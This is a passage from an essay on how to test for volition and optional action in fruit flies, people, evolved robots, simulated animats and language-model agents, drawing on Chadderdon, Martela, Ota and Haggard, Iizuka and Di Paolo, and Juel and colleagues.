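Here R_i is the number of rewards the dot has obtained from option i so far. Suppose the three options have paid out 50, 30 and 20 times. With s = 1, the dot chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match each option's share of the rewards. With s = 0.4, the probabilities are closer to equal, at about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.28. With s = 2, the dot favours the best option more strongly, choosing it with a probability of about 0.66.

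Participants rated the dot with s = 1 as most like a person making voluntary choices. When the researchers told another group that some of the dots showed real people's choices, they also picked this dot as human most often. Less predictable dots scored lower, so people were not simply treating randomness as a sign of volition. The experiment shows which behaviour people take to be voluntary. It also shows that a program with no apparent capacity to control its choices can produce that behaviour, because the dot followed a one-line formula.

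### Structured spontaneity in fruit flies

Neuringer and Jensen changed the consequences of behaviour to see how this affected its variability. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) instead kept everything around the animal as constant as they could and analysed the variability that remained.

Researchers glued fruit flies to small hooks and measured how each one tried to turn as it flew on the spot for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies flew inside a plain white drum, where nothing they did changed what they saw. Two other groups of 13 could rotate a drum marked with a single stripe or a uniform pattern. Even in the white drum, the flies made sudden turns. To test whether these turns were just noise in the flies' nervous systems, the researchers compared the intervals between turns with several models of noise.

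The simplest model was a Poisson process, in which a turn is equally likely at every moment. The flies had too many long intervals to fit it. A Cox process, whose average rate also fluctuates at random, can produce long intervals, so the researchers also looked at the order of the intervals. Suppose a fly's intervals are 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 seconds. Shuffling them might give 1, 9, 1, 9, 9 and 1, which keeps the mix of short and long intervals but loses the pattern of a quick burst followed by slow turning. Shuffled versions of the real flies' sequences had less than a 5% chance of matching the originals on a measure that depends on order. Sequences from the Cox process did not differ reliably from their shuffled versions. A more elaborate model, in which a chain of random processes each set the rate of the next, also failed to match the flies.

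The last test was forecasting. Some fixed rules, such as repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x), produce sequences that look random. Starting from 0.300, this rule gives 0.04 after ten steps, but starting from 0.301 it gives 0.62. Someone who knows the rule can predict the next value from the current one, although small errors soon ruin longer forecasts. With a fair coin, earlier tosses don't help predict later ones. Maye and colleagues fitted models to part of each fly's record and used them to predict the rest. Models that allowed for nonlinear rules of this general kind predicted better than models that did not, especially on the raw measurements of turning force.

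Maye and colleagues concluded that noise alone couldn't explain the turns, and that the flies' brains contain a mechanism that initiates behaviour and is sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later applied different measures to the same recordings and also found little randomness. This supports the statistical result but isn't an independent replication with new flies.

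The step from structured spontaneity to free will is more disputed. Maye and colleagues describe the mechanism as making "voluntariness" a biological trait even in flies. Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, later defended a biological notion of free will. But Gizmodo's *Even animals as simple as fruit flies have free will* quotes him as saying that this basic capacity to choose between options is "not even close to being sufficient" for morality and responsibility. Even the claim that flies have this capacity goes beyond the 2007 data. The analysis shows that past activity inside the fly influenced when it turned, but not that the fly compared turning with flying straight. Nonlinear, hard-to-forecast behavior isn't enough to show choice, because weather also behaves this way.

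Internal causes may also matter less outside the white drum. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that one feature of what a freely flying fly saw could explain 93% of its decisions to turn. The two findings are compatible, since a fly could have an internal source of turns that visual cues usually override. The tethered flies' turning was also not play, because Burghardt requires a relaxed state and Maye and colleagues assumed that the flies were highly motivated to escape.

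### What carries over to machines

Two of Burghardt's criteria, the lack of stress and the lack of function, are easier to check in a simulation than in an animal. The bee researchers inferred a lack of stress from plentiful food, minimal handling and the absence of defensive buzzing. In a simulated forager, hunger and danger are numbers that the experimenter can read and change. Biologists usually study a behaviour's function by depriving animals of it, but Allison and colleagues note that this is often difficult with play, partly for practical reasons. An experimenter can prevent simulated agents from ever pushing pebbles, change nothing else, and compare thousands of lifespans. Researchers have applied play criteria to a language-model agent, although it is less clear what hunger or danger would mean for one.

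An experimenter can also restore a simulated agent's exact state, including its memory, and repeat a choice a thousand times, which helps to identify the source of variability. In *Collective action or individual choice* (2021), Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues gave fruit flies a choice between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, and about 70% chose the bright one. This could happen if every fly had a 70% chance of choosing the bright arm each time, or if 70% of the flies always chose it. The researchers retested the flies and concluded that both individual character and spontaneity played a part.

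Variability is much weaker evidence in a machine, because a programmer can put it there. A random number generator will keep an agent from repeating itself, and timing the agent's turns with a rule like 4x(1 − x) will give them the kind of nonlinear order that Maye and colleagues looked for. The experimenter should therefore read the code first, then rerun the agent with the same random numbers to see which differences in behaviour remain.

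Functional variability, which Neuringer and Jensen associate with volition, is also easy to produce. An agent that uses softmax selection with a temperature of 0.25 picks each of two actions half the time if both are worth 1. If experience raises the value of one action to 2, the agent picks it about 98% of the time. The agent has become more predictable because of the results of its actions, but the only internal change was to one number in a fixed formula.

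## Tests of volition proposed for machines

In a 2008 paper in *Adaptive Behavior*, Chadderdon treats volition as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and proposes a scale for rating both machines and animals. He defines volition as "the capacity for adaptive decision-making". In his sense, a system makes decisions if its surroundings and its internal state (hunger, for example) select what it does. Its decisions are adaptive if the selected behaviour helps to meet a goal.

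### A scale in place of a single test

Chadderdon first considers a simpler test, in which a system has volition if it can behave differently in similar surroundings. The reasoning is that if the surroundings haven't changed, the difference must come from inside the system. *The psychology of volition* similarly describes voluntary acts as ones that, unlike reflexes, an observer can't fully predict from what came before.

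A thermostat passes this test. Suppose it turns the heating on when a room cools to 19°C and off when the room warms to 21°C. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room last reached. Many video-game characters also pass. Chadderdon rejects the test because it puts them in the same class as people, who can plan ahead and reflect on what they do.

His scale has four levels, divided into thirteen sublevels, and each sublevel above the lowest has a "litmus test". The investigator starts at the bottom and works upwards until the system fails a test. The system's rating is the last sublevel it passed.

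| Level | Kind of system | Litmus test | Chadderdon's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Inanimate object | None (the default) | Rocks, cups |
| 0.1 | Schizoid automaton | Does it act without an obvious outside push? | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
| 0.2 | Reactive automaton | Do outside events change what it does? | Running engines |
| 1.0 | Value-driven automaton | Does it seem to approach or avoid anything? | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
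| 1.1 | Modal value-driven automaton | Do its goals change with its surroundings or bodily state? | Single-celled organisms, Pac-Man ghosts |
| 2.0 | Pavlovian organism | Does it develop new, useful habits of approach or avoidance? | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 | Ideational organism | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animals that keep a cue in mind |
| 2.2 | Recollective organism | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Animals that remember events |
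| 2.3 | Deliberative organism | Can it evaluate several options without acting on them? | Animals that navigate complex spaces |
| 3.0 | Social organism | Does it send social cues and respond to them selectively? | Rats, dogs |
| 3.1 | Manipulative organism | Can it pick up objects and move them? | Monkeys, apes |
| 3.2 | Symbolic organism | Does its language have both syntax and meaning? | Humans before writing |
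| 3.3 | Cultural organism | Does it store knowledge in symbols outside itself? | Modern humans |

Observing the system's behavior is enough for most of the lower tests. Deliberation is harder to establish, because an animal with working memory and a good history of reinforcement can solve complicated tasks without comparing options. Chadderdon suggests looking inside the system to see whether it retrieves and evaluates one memory, then another, before it acts.

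### Rating four machines

Chadderdon rates a clock at 0.1 because it acts on its own but does the same thing whatever happens around it. He rates a Pac-Man ghost at 1.1 because its goal changes with its situation: it chases the player until the player eats a power pellet, then runs away. The ghost fails the test for 2.0 because it never learns.

Chadderdon associates Level 2.0 with reinforcement learning but doesn't rate a forager like the one in earlier sections. If it seeks berries when hungry and rests when full, it passes the test for 1.1, and while it is still learning it also passes the test for 2.0. Without memory of earlier observations, it rates no higher. If the experimenter switches learning off and keeps the finished policy running, the forager can no longer develop new habits and drops back to 1.1. Chadderdon similarly puts many evolved agents at Level 1 because they learn only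 across generations. The forager might behave the same just before and just after the switch, so a short observation may not reveal whether it can still develop new habits, which its rating depends on.

He also wrote long before today's language-model agents. He suggested that the chatbots of his day might belong at 0.0 because they sat idle until someone typed, and a language model that only answers messages has the same problem. But a program can also run the model in a loop, with tools and a file of notes. The model can then work for hours after one instruction, so it arguably acts on its own. It responds to error messages, tries to get its code to run, and switches goals when conditions change. If it notes that a website is unreliable and avoids the site the next day, it has formed a useful habit with the help of long-term memory. The text it is processing serves as working memory. It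 can write out several plans and compare them before acting, although the written comparison may not determine its choice.

Such an agent can also exchange messages with other agents. Chadderdon allows virtual objects to count for manipulation, so moving files might qualify. Someone who denies that the agent's words mean anything to it would rate it no higher than 3.1. Otherwise it reaches 3.3, the same level as modern humans, because it keeps its knowledge in written notes.

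It is hard to believe that adding a loop and a file of notes could raise an unchanged model from the level of a rock to that of a person. Part of the problem is the order of the levels. Chadderdon doubted that machines could truly use symbols before reaching the lower levels, but language models learned to produce language first, and programmers added the loop and the notes later. The tests also measure only whether a system can do something, so two systems at the same level may differ enormously in how well they do it.

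### Acts that serve no goal

The main difficulty in applying Chadderdon's definition of volition to optional actions is the word "adaptive". Suppose a well-fed forager turns over a stone when nothing it wants depends on the stone. The act serves no goal, so under this definition it does not count as an exercise of volition. Some neuroscientists take almost the opposite view. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* gives the example of a shopper reaching for one of several identical cartons of milk. Much research on volition treats such arbitrary acts as the purest form of free choice, though this view has its critics.

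Chadderdon could reply that a goal doesn't have to concern survival. In a note, he says that by "adaptive" he means only that the behaviour meets a goal. If the forager wanted to see what was under the stone, turning it over was adaptive. But this reply needs independent evidence of the goal, such as the forager's willingness to work to reach the stone, because anyone can invent a goal to fit a movement.

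Even then, play fits the definition badly. Chadderdon describes a goal as a target state in the environment that the agent tries to approach or avoid, and he stresses that this state is external to the agent. A bee that rolls a ball just to roll it may not be trying to bring about any such state.

A defender could also point out that the scale rates systems, not individual acts. A woman who can deliberate still has that capacity while she drums her fingers on a table, so we can't use her high rating to determine whether she chose to drum them.

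The defender could also accept the result and say that an aimless act was never a choice. On this view, the shopper chose to buy milk, and something like a coin toss determined which carton. That seems right about the cartons and the forager's random leg twitch. It doesn't apply to optional actions in general, because the shopper could also have gone home without milk and survived.

### Free will as the best explanation

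An investigator can ask what we have to assume about a system to make sense of its behaviour, instead of listing its abilities. List (2025) takes this approach in *Can AI systems have free will?* and counts a system as having free will in a practical sense if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it then does.

Frank Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. To have what he calls functional free will, a system must have goals, face real alternatives, and act on its intentions. He argues that Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, meets all three conditions, because assuming that it does is the only workable way to explain its behaviour. His other case is an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. According to The Debrief, Martela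 says he examined only these two systems but expects the approach to apply broadly.

For example, suppose a Minecraft agent digs up iron ore. In principle, someone could trace this act through every calculation in its language model, but the result would be too long for anyone to follow. If we assume instead that the agent wants an iron pickaxe and chose mining over gathering wood, we can predict that it will soon need a furnace to smelt the ore.

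Whether this is the only workable explanation depends partly on who is explaining. A Pac-Man player may have to think of the ghosts as wanting to catch her, whereas the game's programmer can predict them from the code. Martela could answer with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whom Chadderdon also relies. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and someone could in principle build a chess player out of them. An observer could tell from its moves that it was trying to win, but not from individual cells. Its goal would therefore be a real pattern in its behaviour, even though every cell follows a rule.

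*Compatibilist libertarianism*, a critique of List's wider theory of free will, objects that physical determinism would still leave the agent with no alternatives. Martela avoids this dispute by claiming only functional free will. He doesn't claim that an agent's intentions change the course of physical events, or that Voyager is conscious.

A more difficult objection in Voyager's case is that people supply such an agent's goals through its prompt, the written instructions given to the language model. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* similarly argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within objectives that people programmed in advance.

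The objection is partly right. If the prompt tells a Minecraft agent to discover as many different things as it can, the agent's interest in discovery comes from the prompt. But the agent may still decide for itself whether to explore a cave or build a boat, just as people choose what to eat without having chosen to feel hunger. If it explores a cave when its survival doesn't require it, the act is optional in that sense, but the instruction already explains why it was exploring. An experimenter could test the instruction's effect by deleting only that line. If the exploring stops, the line was sustaining it. If it continues, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the model's training or in another part of the program.

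Under Martela's conditions, the agent would have functional free will with or without the line, as long as its behaviour still needed the same kind of explanation. The conditions don't distinguish a goal that someone assigned from one that the agent developed.

### An opponent that punishes habits

In *Autonomous behaviour and the limits of human volition*, the psychologists Ota, Charles and Haggard (2023) measured whether people can break their own habits when an opponent exploits them. They call this capacity adaptive autonomy. An adaptively autonomous person isn't bound by immediate triggers or routine but still acts in a way that suits the situation, so random twitching would not qualify.

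Their 152 participants played a game in which they chose when to act. As Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New study examines the dynamics of adaptive autonomy in human volition*, describes it, they pressed a key to deliver food while trying to avoid virtual birds that intercepted it. The birds predicted each key press from earlier ones, and nobody told the participants how. After a baseline block that penalised immediate responses, the birds exploited a different habit in each of three blocks:

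- a preference for certain times, such as always acting early;
- a pattern across trials, such as early, late, early, late;
- a dependence on results, such as repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss.

Participants avoided the birds on 96.6% of trials in the baseline block, then on 64.3%, 59.0% and 56.9% in the other three. These figures don't directly measure freedom from habit, because even a player without habits will sometimes meet a bird by chance. Ota and colleagues concluded that people could free themselves from preferred times and from patterns across trials, but could not stop the last result from influencing their next choice, even when this hurt their performance. Everyone faced the opponents in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

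Ota and Haggard (2023), in a conference abstract with the same title, report a follow-up experiment that suggests people can adapt without consciously understanding what the birds were punishing, apparently by learning what the opponent would do. *Freedom through understanding* used a similar game and told only one of two groups the opponent's rules, but both groups became less predictable.

The method should work on a simulated agent with few changes. Suppose a forager can visit any of three patches, and a rival tries to get there first. If the forager goes to patch A 60% of the time, a rival that counts its visits can beat it there 60% of the time by always going to A. If the forager cycles from A to B to C, counting visits doesn't help, because it visits all three equally often, but a rival that learns which patch follows which can beat it every time. A third rival would also record whether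 the forager's last visit succeeded. Brockbank and Vul's *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* offers more models for such rivals. Adults in the study played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different pattern in their play.

The experimenter also needs a rival that doesn't exploit the agent's habits. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites the case of macaques that played against a computer of this kind and made the same move more than 90% of the time. The macaques may have had no reason to vary their moves, so regular behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck in a habit. The experimenter can learn this only from how the behaviour changes when a rival starts to exploit the habit. Copies of one trained forager can each face a different rival, so the order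 in which an agent meets its rivals can't affect the results.

A forager that picks patches at random loses to any of these rivals only a third of the time, even though it doesn't adapt to anything. To distinguish it from a forager that controls its own behaviour, the experimenter could add a partner who brings extra food whenever it correctly guesses where the forager will go. A forager that controls its behaviour should then become more predictable, while the random one will go on as before.

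The forager may need the food, so none of this yet tests optional action. A further test could use a forager that has a full store and has shown it will work to reach pebbles. The rival would take pebbles instead of berries. If the forager still breaks its habits to reach the pebbles, it is controlling an activity it doesn't need to survive.

### Why no test detects indeterminism

A sceptic might say that a forager could pass all these tests and still be an automaton. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Hadley argues that no conceivable test could distinguish an undetermined agent's decisions from a deterministic agent's.

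In one thought experiment, a clockwork figure at a fairground pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it. The simplest version always drinks. Another drinks every second time, and adding a slower cog that reverses the decision on every seventh turn makes the pattern hard to guess. Ten cogs, each with ten possible settings, give ten billion internal states. An engineer who could see the cogs could predict every decision, but an outside observer could not.

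Replacing the cogs with a quantum device, whose output physicists regard as truly undetermined, would not change how the figure looks from outside. Hadley points out that someone could record the device's output and cut it into the teeth of a wheel. The wheel would produce the same decisions, even though it is fully deterministic. He acknowledges that physicists can distinguish quantum from classical randomness using pairs of entangled particles, but this takes extreme isolation and cold, and he sees no evidence that anything similar happens in our heads.

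The argument also applies to tests in which the examiner responds to the agent. If the examiner chooses between two moves in each of 20 rounds, a table of about 2.1 million entries can hold a reply to every possible sequence of moves. A deterministic machine that looks up its replies in this table can match any agent's record in the test.

This argument doesn't apply to tests of function, because they don't try to detect indeterminism. Chadderdon's scale separates a clock from a learning robot even if both are deterministic, because only the robot changes its habits with experience. Similarly, the birds would more often catch a machine that always acted early than one that learned to vary its timing. Hadley himself thinks a computer could in principle have the ordinary property that people call free will. His model is a deterministic agent that values independence and acts on challenges,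 including ones it sets itself, and so builds up a record of being able to do otherwise.

His wheel does make it harder to infer a process from behaviour alone. Suppose an engineer records the key presses of a person who did well against the birds and cuts them into a wheel. If the birds follow fixed rules and start from the same state, the wheel will do exactly as well as the person, without learning anything about the birds. Testing with new birds would reveal the wheel's limits, but a large enough table of replies could still pass. The experimenter has to examine what happens inside an agent to find out whether it compared its options or looked up an answer.

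## Evolved controllers tested for choices that come from within

A simulated evolved agent is driven by a small neural network, called its controller, which may have only eight or ten units. A controller this small is easier to examine than a larger one because an experimenter can record, reset or disable any unit. Two research groups used controllers of this size to study whether an agent's behaviour came from within. One group changed a robot's surroundings to see whether it would stick to a preference. The other calculated which units had caused each movement.

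Neither group gave its agents an energy store or any way to die, so no action was necessary for survival and every action was trivially optional. The experiments are more informative about whether the agents caused their own actions and whether they chose them.

### A robot with two lights

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, simulated a round, two-wheeled robot on an unlimited flat plane. Two kinds of light, A and B, could appear, and the robot had a pair of sensors for each kind. Of its ten neurons, four received input from the sensors, two drove the wheels, and four were internal. Each neuron had a firing rate between 0 and 1.

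The connections between neurons could change while the robot was moving about. This plasticity depended on two homeostatic regions, which for the internal neurons were firing rates of 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. The connection from neuron i to neuron j changed according to the rule

Δw_ji = η_ji z_i p(z_j)

Here z_i and z_j are the two firing rates, η_ji is a learning rate set by evolution, and p is zero whenever z_j is inside a homeostatic region. Outside these regions, the rule pushes z_j back towards one of them. When z_j is 0.1, for example, p is positive and the incoming connections strengthen. When z_j is 0.45, p is negative and they weaken until z_j falls below 0.4. The idea comes from Ashby, who proposed that an organism reorganises itself when its essential variables leave their bounds and stops once they return.

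The researchers assigned one region of each internal neuron to light A and the other to light B. They then evolved a population of 60 robots in four situations: A alone, B alone, a steady A with a blinking B, and a steady B with a blinking A. When there were two lights, the robot had to approach the steady one. Its fitness on each trial was

(F_D + F_P) F_H

F_D is the proportion of the original distance to the target that the robot closed, and F_P is the proportion of the trial it spent within 15 units of the target. F_H is the average homeostasis score of the robot's neurons. At each step, a neuron scores 1 if its firing rate is in the region for the target light, 0 if it is in the region for the other light, and 0.5 if it is in neither.

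Suppose a robot starts 120 units from the light, finishes 6 units away and spends 60% of the trial nearby. F_D is then 0.95 and F_P is 0.6. The robot's fitness is about 1.40 if F_H is 0.9 but only 0.31 if F_H is 0.2, even though it moves in the same way. Selection therefore favoured robots whose neurons settled into one condition when the robot approached A and another when it approached B.

After evolution, the researchers took one successful robot and showed it both lights at once, with neither blinking. They did this 100 times in a row, moving the lights each time. Apart from a detour on the first presentation, while its connections were still settling, the robot went to one light or the other and never got stuck between them. It switched lights only four times, whereas random choices would have produced about 50 switches.

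### What made the robot switch

The researchers repeated the run but froze the robot's connections at the 20th or the 50th presentation, before a switch was due. In both cases, the robot kept going to the light it already preferred until the test ended. Networks of this kind can sometimes move between stable states without any change in their connections, but this one did not in either test.

In another test, the researchers swapped the two lights while the robot was on its way to A, a journey that normally took about 750 time steps. If they swapped them early, the robot turned and followed A to its new position. If they waited more than 350 steps, the robot was so close to A's old position that the sudden strong signal from B outweighed A's, and it stayed with B.

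They also removed one of the lights during the journey. When they removed A and left B in place, the robot usually did not go to B, although B was now the only light. B was within range, since the robot found A when the researchers instead moved A to B's position and removed B. The light was equally strong in both cases, and the robot was in the same state when the change occurred.

Iizuka and Di Paolo regard this as very strong evidence that the robot's internal dynamics sustained its preference, because evolution had rewarded robots for approaching a light that appeared alone. During evolution, however, the kind of target never changed within a run, and the researchers reset the connections before each new run, so no robot used to visiting A had been tested with B alone. Ignoring B brought this robot no benefit, but there is no evidence that similar behaviour had lowered its ancestors'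 fitness. The behaviour looks like a by-product of the stability that evolution rewarded.

The robot's surroundings also affected how often it switched. With lights in random positions, it changed its preference an average of 1.16 times per 100 presentations. When each new pair of lights appeared in the same position relative to its body, the average fell to 0.25. With lights that never moved, it fell to 0.039 over an equally long period. The robot therefore switched unusually often in the run with four switches, although these averages counted a preference only if it visited the same light more than three times in a row. Random changes in the robot's surroundings seem to have set off most of its switches, but whether a change had any effect depended on the robot's state at the time.

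To measure this, Iizuka and Di Paolo restored the robot to its exact state at various points in the original run and tried many positions for the lights. From its state at presentation 20, it went to B almost wherever the lights were. From its state at presentation 50, it went to A almost as consistently. But from its states at presentations 25 and 95, its destination depended on where the lights were. They call the first two cases strong commitment and the other two weak commitment.

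### Persistence and choice

This robot had a preference that depended on its own history, unlike a program that breaks ties at random. Its actions affected its firing rates, which determined whether its connections changed, and those changes affected what it did next. The forager's random leg twitch did not depend on the forager's past.

But persistence is weak evidence of choice. A rusty weathervane also keeps pointing the same way when the wind changes, until a gust is strong enough to turn it, so it would count as strongly committed by the robustness test alone. The robot is more interesting because its commitment grew and faded as it interacted with the lights, but nothing in the experiment shows that it compared A with B.

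Iizuka and Di Paolo compare the robot's behaviour to a mistake made by babies between 7 and 12 months old, who often look for a toy where they found it before, even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. A related study by Wood and Di Paolo reproduced this pattern of errors with the same two-region mechanism. So the robot's persistent preference for A may be closer to a habit it can't break than to a decision. In the game with the virtual birds, people showed autonomy by abandoning habits that no longer suited the situation, whereas the robot kept to its habit and ignored the only available light.

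Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one robot in depth, chosen because it was successful, and they present the results as a source of hypotheses. Its approach to B was less stable than its approach to A, and one or two internal neurons sometimes stayed in A's region while the robot went to B. They had not yet compared it with robots whose connections could not change, so it is unclear how much plasticity is needed for this kind of persistence.

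More importantly, the researchers decided where the homeostatic regions were and which light each belonged to, and evolution had rewarded the robot for approaching both lights, so it was choosing between two activities it had been given. Iizuka and Di Paolo describe these as "externally-provided goals" and suggest that a more autonomous agent would form its own stable regions through its activity. A robot might show that it had formed its own goal by taking up something evolution had never rewarded, such as circling between the lights, and returning to it after an interruption.

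### An agent that instructs itself

In a companion paper, *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) built an agent to show what is wrong with a much simpler method of making agents that seem to set their own goals. The agent moves left and right beneath falling circles and diamonds. It tries to catch circles when an outside signal is 0 and diamonds when the signal is 1. The best evolved agents followed the signal correctly more than 85% of the time.

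The researchers then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two neurons that oscillates when the agent sees nothing. When an object appears, the circuit settles at a high or a low value, depending on where it was in its cycle, and this value becomes the instruction. The agent now catches some circles and some diamonds and avoids others of each, which an observer might call capricious.

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that this is not autonomy. The circuit could be in another room, sending its instructions by remote control, so the designers have only replaced a human controller with a mechanical one. They conclude that autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised and how it reorganises itself, and that it "is not a function" that a designer can add as a module.

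The remote-control argument may also wrongly count against human decisions, since in principle someone could move part of a person's brain to another room and connect it by radio without making her decisions any less her own. A better reason to doubt that the self-instructing agent's choices come from within is that nothing it does can change how its circuit works. The circuit would keep producing the same kind of instruction even if the agent became very bad at catching diamonds. In the two-light robot, however, the connections that produced a behaviour could change when that behaviour disturbed the neurons' stability.

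Di Paolo and Iizuka don't claim that the two-light robot is autonomous either. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes that generate and sustain its identity, and that would run down without one another. A living cell meets this definition, but the robot doesn't, because its body, sensors and wiring stay intact whatever it does. The definition is demanding, and someone who thinks choice requires only comparison and control could reject it. But it explains why Di Paolo and Iizuka think a homeostatic mechanism is a step toward autonomy and adding an oscillator doesn't lead there.

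Di Paolo and Iizuka also explain why evolutionary experiments may rarely produce optional behaviour. Researchers usually test each robot from many starting positions and keep those that reach the target reliably. This favours robots that ignore distractions and stay beside the target once they arrive, which Di Paolo and Iizuka compare to moths at a flame. An animal that has finished one task often has a period in which almost anything could attract its attention. Selection for reliable performance tends to remove such periods, so an experimenter who scores only the task may never see what an agent would do with free time.

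Evolution can also get stuck on a mediocre solution. Di Paolo and Iizuka cite an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a light stood next to a hidden goal in half the trials and far from it in the other half. Robots could have learned which kind of trial they were in, but when fitness depended only on finding the goal, they evolved a fixed strategy, such as always going left, which worked half the time. To get robots that learned, the experimenters had to reward them for approaching the light in the early generations. So if an evolved agent doesn't play or explore, that is weak evidence that evolution cannot produce such behaviour.

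### Tracing a movement to its causes

Di Paolo and Iizuka think it is unhelpful to look for either an internal or an external cause of an agent's behaviour, because behaviour always has both. But the balance between the two might differ from one action to the next. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, developed a way to measure this balance in simulated agents called animats.

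An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while blocks fall diagonally towards it, one at a time. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its controller has up to eight nodes, each either on or off: two sensors (S1 and S2), two motors (M1 and M2) and four hidden nodes (A, B, C and D) that connect them. The animat moves left if only M1 is on, moves right if only M2 is on, and otherwise stays still.

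To find the cause of a motor's state, Juel and colleagues work out what that state reveals about the nodes one step earlier. In simplified form, the causal strength α of an earlier state x for a later state y is

α = min_Ψ log₂ [ p(x | y) / p_Ψ(x | y) ]

The numerator is the probability of the earlier state given the later one. The denominator is the same probability after splitting the link between them into independent parts, and Ψ is the split that makes the least difference. The set of earlier nodes with the highest α is the actual cause.

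An AND node turns on only if both of its inputs are on. Before we know its state, the four combinations of inputs are equally likely. If the node is on, both inputs must have been on, so the probability of that combination rises from 1/4 to 1, and its causal strength is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If instead the first input was off and the second was on, the node is off. Three combinations are compatible with the node being off, and the first input is off in two of them. The probability that the first input was off therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a causal strength of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The second input is not part of the cause, because being on did nothing to keep the node off. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) reports the same two values for another simulated agent.

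Juel and colleagues analyze a transition in which an animat moves right at step 15. Motor M1 is off because S2 and D were on at step 14, with a causal strength of 1.415 bits. Motor M2 is on because S2 was on while B and C were off, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The combined state of the two motors has its own cause, also S2, B and C, which adds 0.415 bits. S1 connects to both motors, but its state did not contribute to this movement. When the same animat moves right again at step 32, S1 is part of the cause, so the same movement can have different causes on different occasions.

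To separate internal causes from external ones, the researchers divide each causal strength equally among the nodes in the cause. D therefore gets half of the 1.415 bits, while B and C together get two thirds of each 0.415 bits. The hidden nodes account for about 1.26 of the 2.245 bits in total, so by this measure about 56% of the movement's direct cause was internal.

However, a hidden node may be on only because a sensor was on a moment earlier. The researchers therefore trace the causes back in time, starting with all the nodes that contributed at step 14 (S2, B, C and D). They look at step 13 for the causes of those nodes' states, then find the causes of those causes, and so on. They stop after 15 steps, or earlier if only sensors are left, since the environment sets the sensors. A long trail through the hidden nodes indicates that the animat's past activity was still affecting what it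 did.

### Internal causes and the demands of a task

Juel and colleagues evolved animats under three conditions, based on tasks from an earlier study, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. For each condition they ran 50 separate populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations, selecting animats by the percentage of blocks they handled correctly.

| Condition | Sensors | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Reached 80% success |
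|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

An animat needs some memory in every condition, because a single glimpse of a block doesn't show which way the block is moving. With only one sensor, the animat also has to work out the block's size over several steps. As expected, the hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes in successful one-sensor animats than in baseline animats.

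In the hard task, by contrast, the direct causes of each movement involved more nodes than at baseline, but the share due to hidden nodes was about the same. When the researchers traced the causes back in time, they found longer and more complex chains in both difficult conditions than at baseline, with greater causal strength in both the sensors and the hidden nodes. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the total causal strength only in the one-sensor animats.

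The one-sensor results come mainly from the 11 animats that learned the task well, and restricting the comparison to them affected every measure of the causal chains. Juel and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a cause always counts as a cause. If it doesn't, a long chain shows that activity persisted inside the animat but not that the earliest links caused the movement.

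These results show why internal causes need to be distinguished from optionality. Suppose a small block is about to land just to the right of a one-sensor animat, which can no longer see the block and has one step left to reach it. Moving right is the only way to catch the block, yet the movement may be caused mostly by hidden nodes that have stored the block's direction. In this experiment, internal causes became more important when the animats had less information from outside, and not because they had more freedom.

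A high score doesn't indicate choice either. If an animat ignored its sensors and always moved right, its hidden nodes could account for 100% of the causes of its movements. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly argue that a system driven only by its internal dynamics is not self-determined, because its behavior doesn't depend on its situation.

### Same behaviour, different causes

Later work suggests that the demands of a task explain only part of the variation. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares many proposed measures of autonomy in agents evolved to follow a path. In one condition, the symbols for left and right turns always had the same meaning. In the other two, their meaning changed from trial to trial, so agents benefited from learning and remembering it. Of the 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every path.

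The agents in the two harder conditions had about 3.4 hidden units on average, compared with 1.9. But the share of direct causes due to hidden units varied widely among agents in the same condition, and it did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. One agent from the easiest condition had a high share even though it didn't need to remember what symbols meant. Evolution can produce differently wired controllers for the same task, and some rely on hidden units more than others.

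Two agents may therefore behave identically but differ in how far their actions come from within. Albantakis accepts this and argues that how a system does something matters for its autonomy. Someone who cares only about what an agent can do would consider the two equally autonomous. Albantakis's view is more plausible for the question of choice, as Hadley's wheel of recorded decisions suggests.

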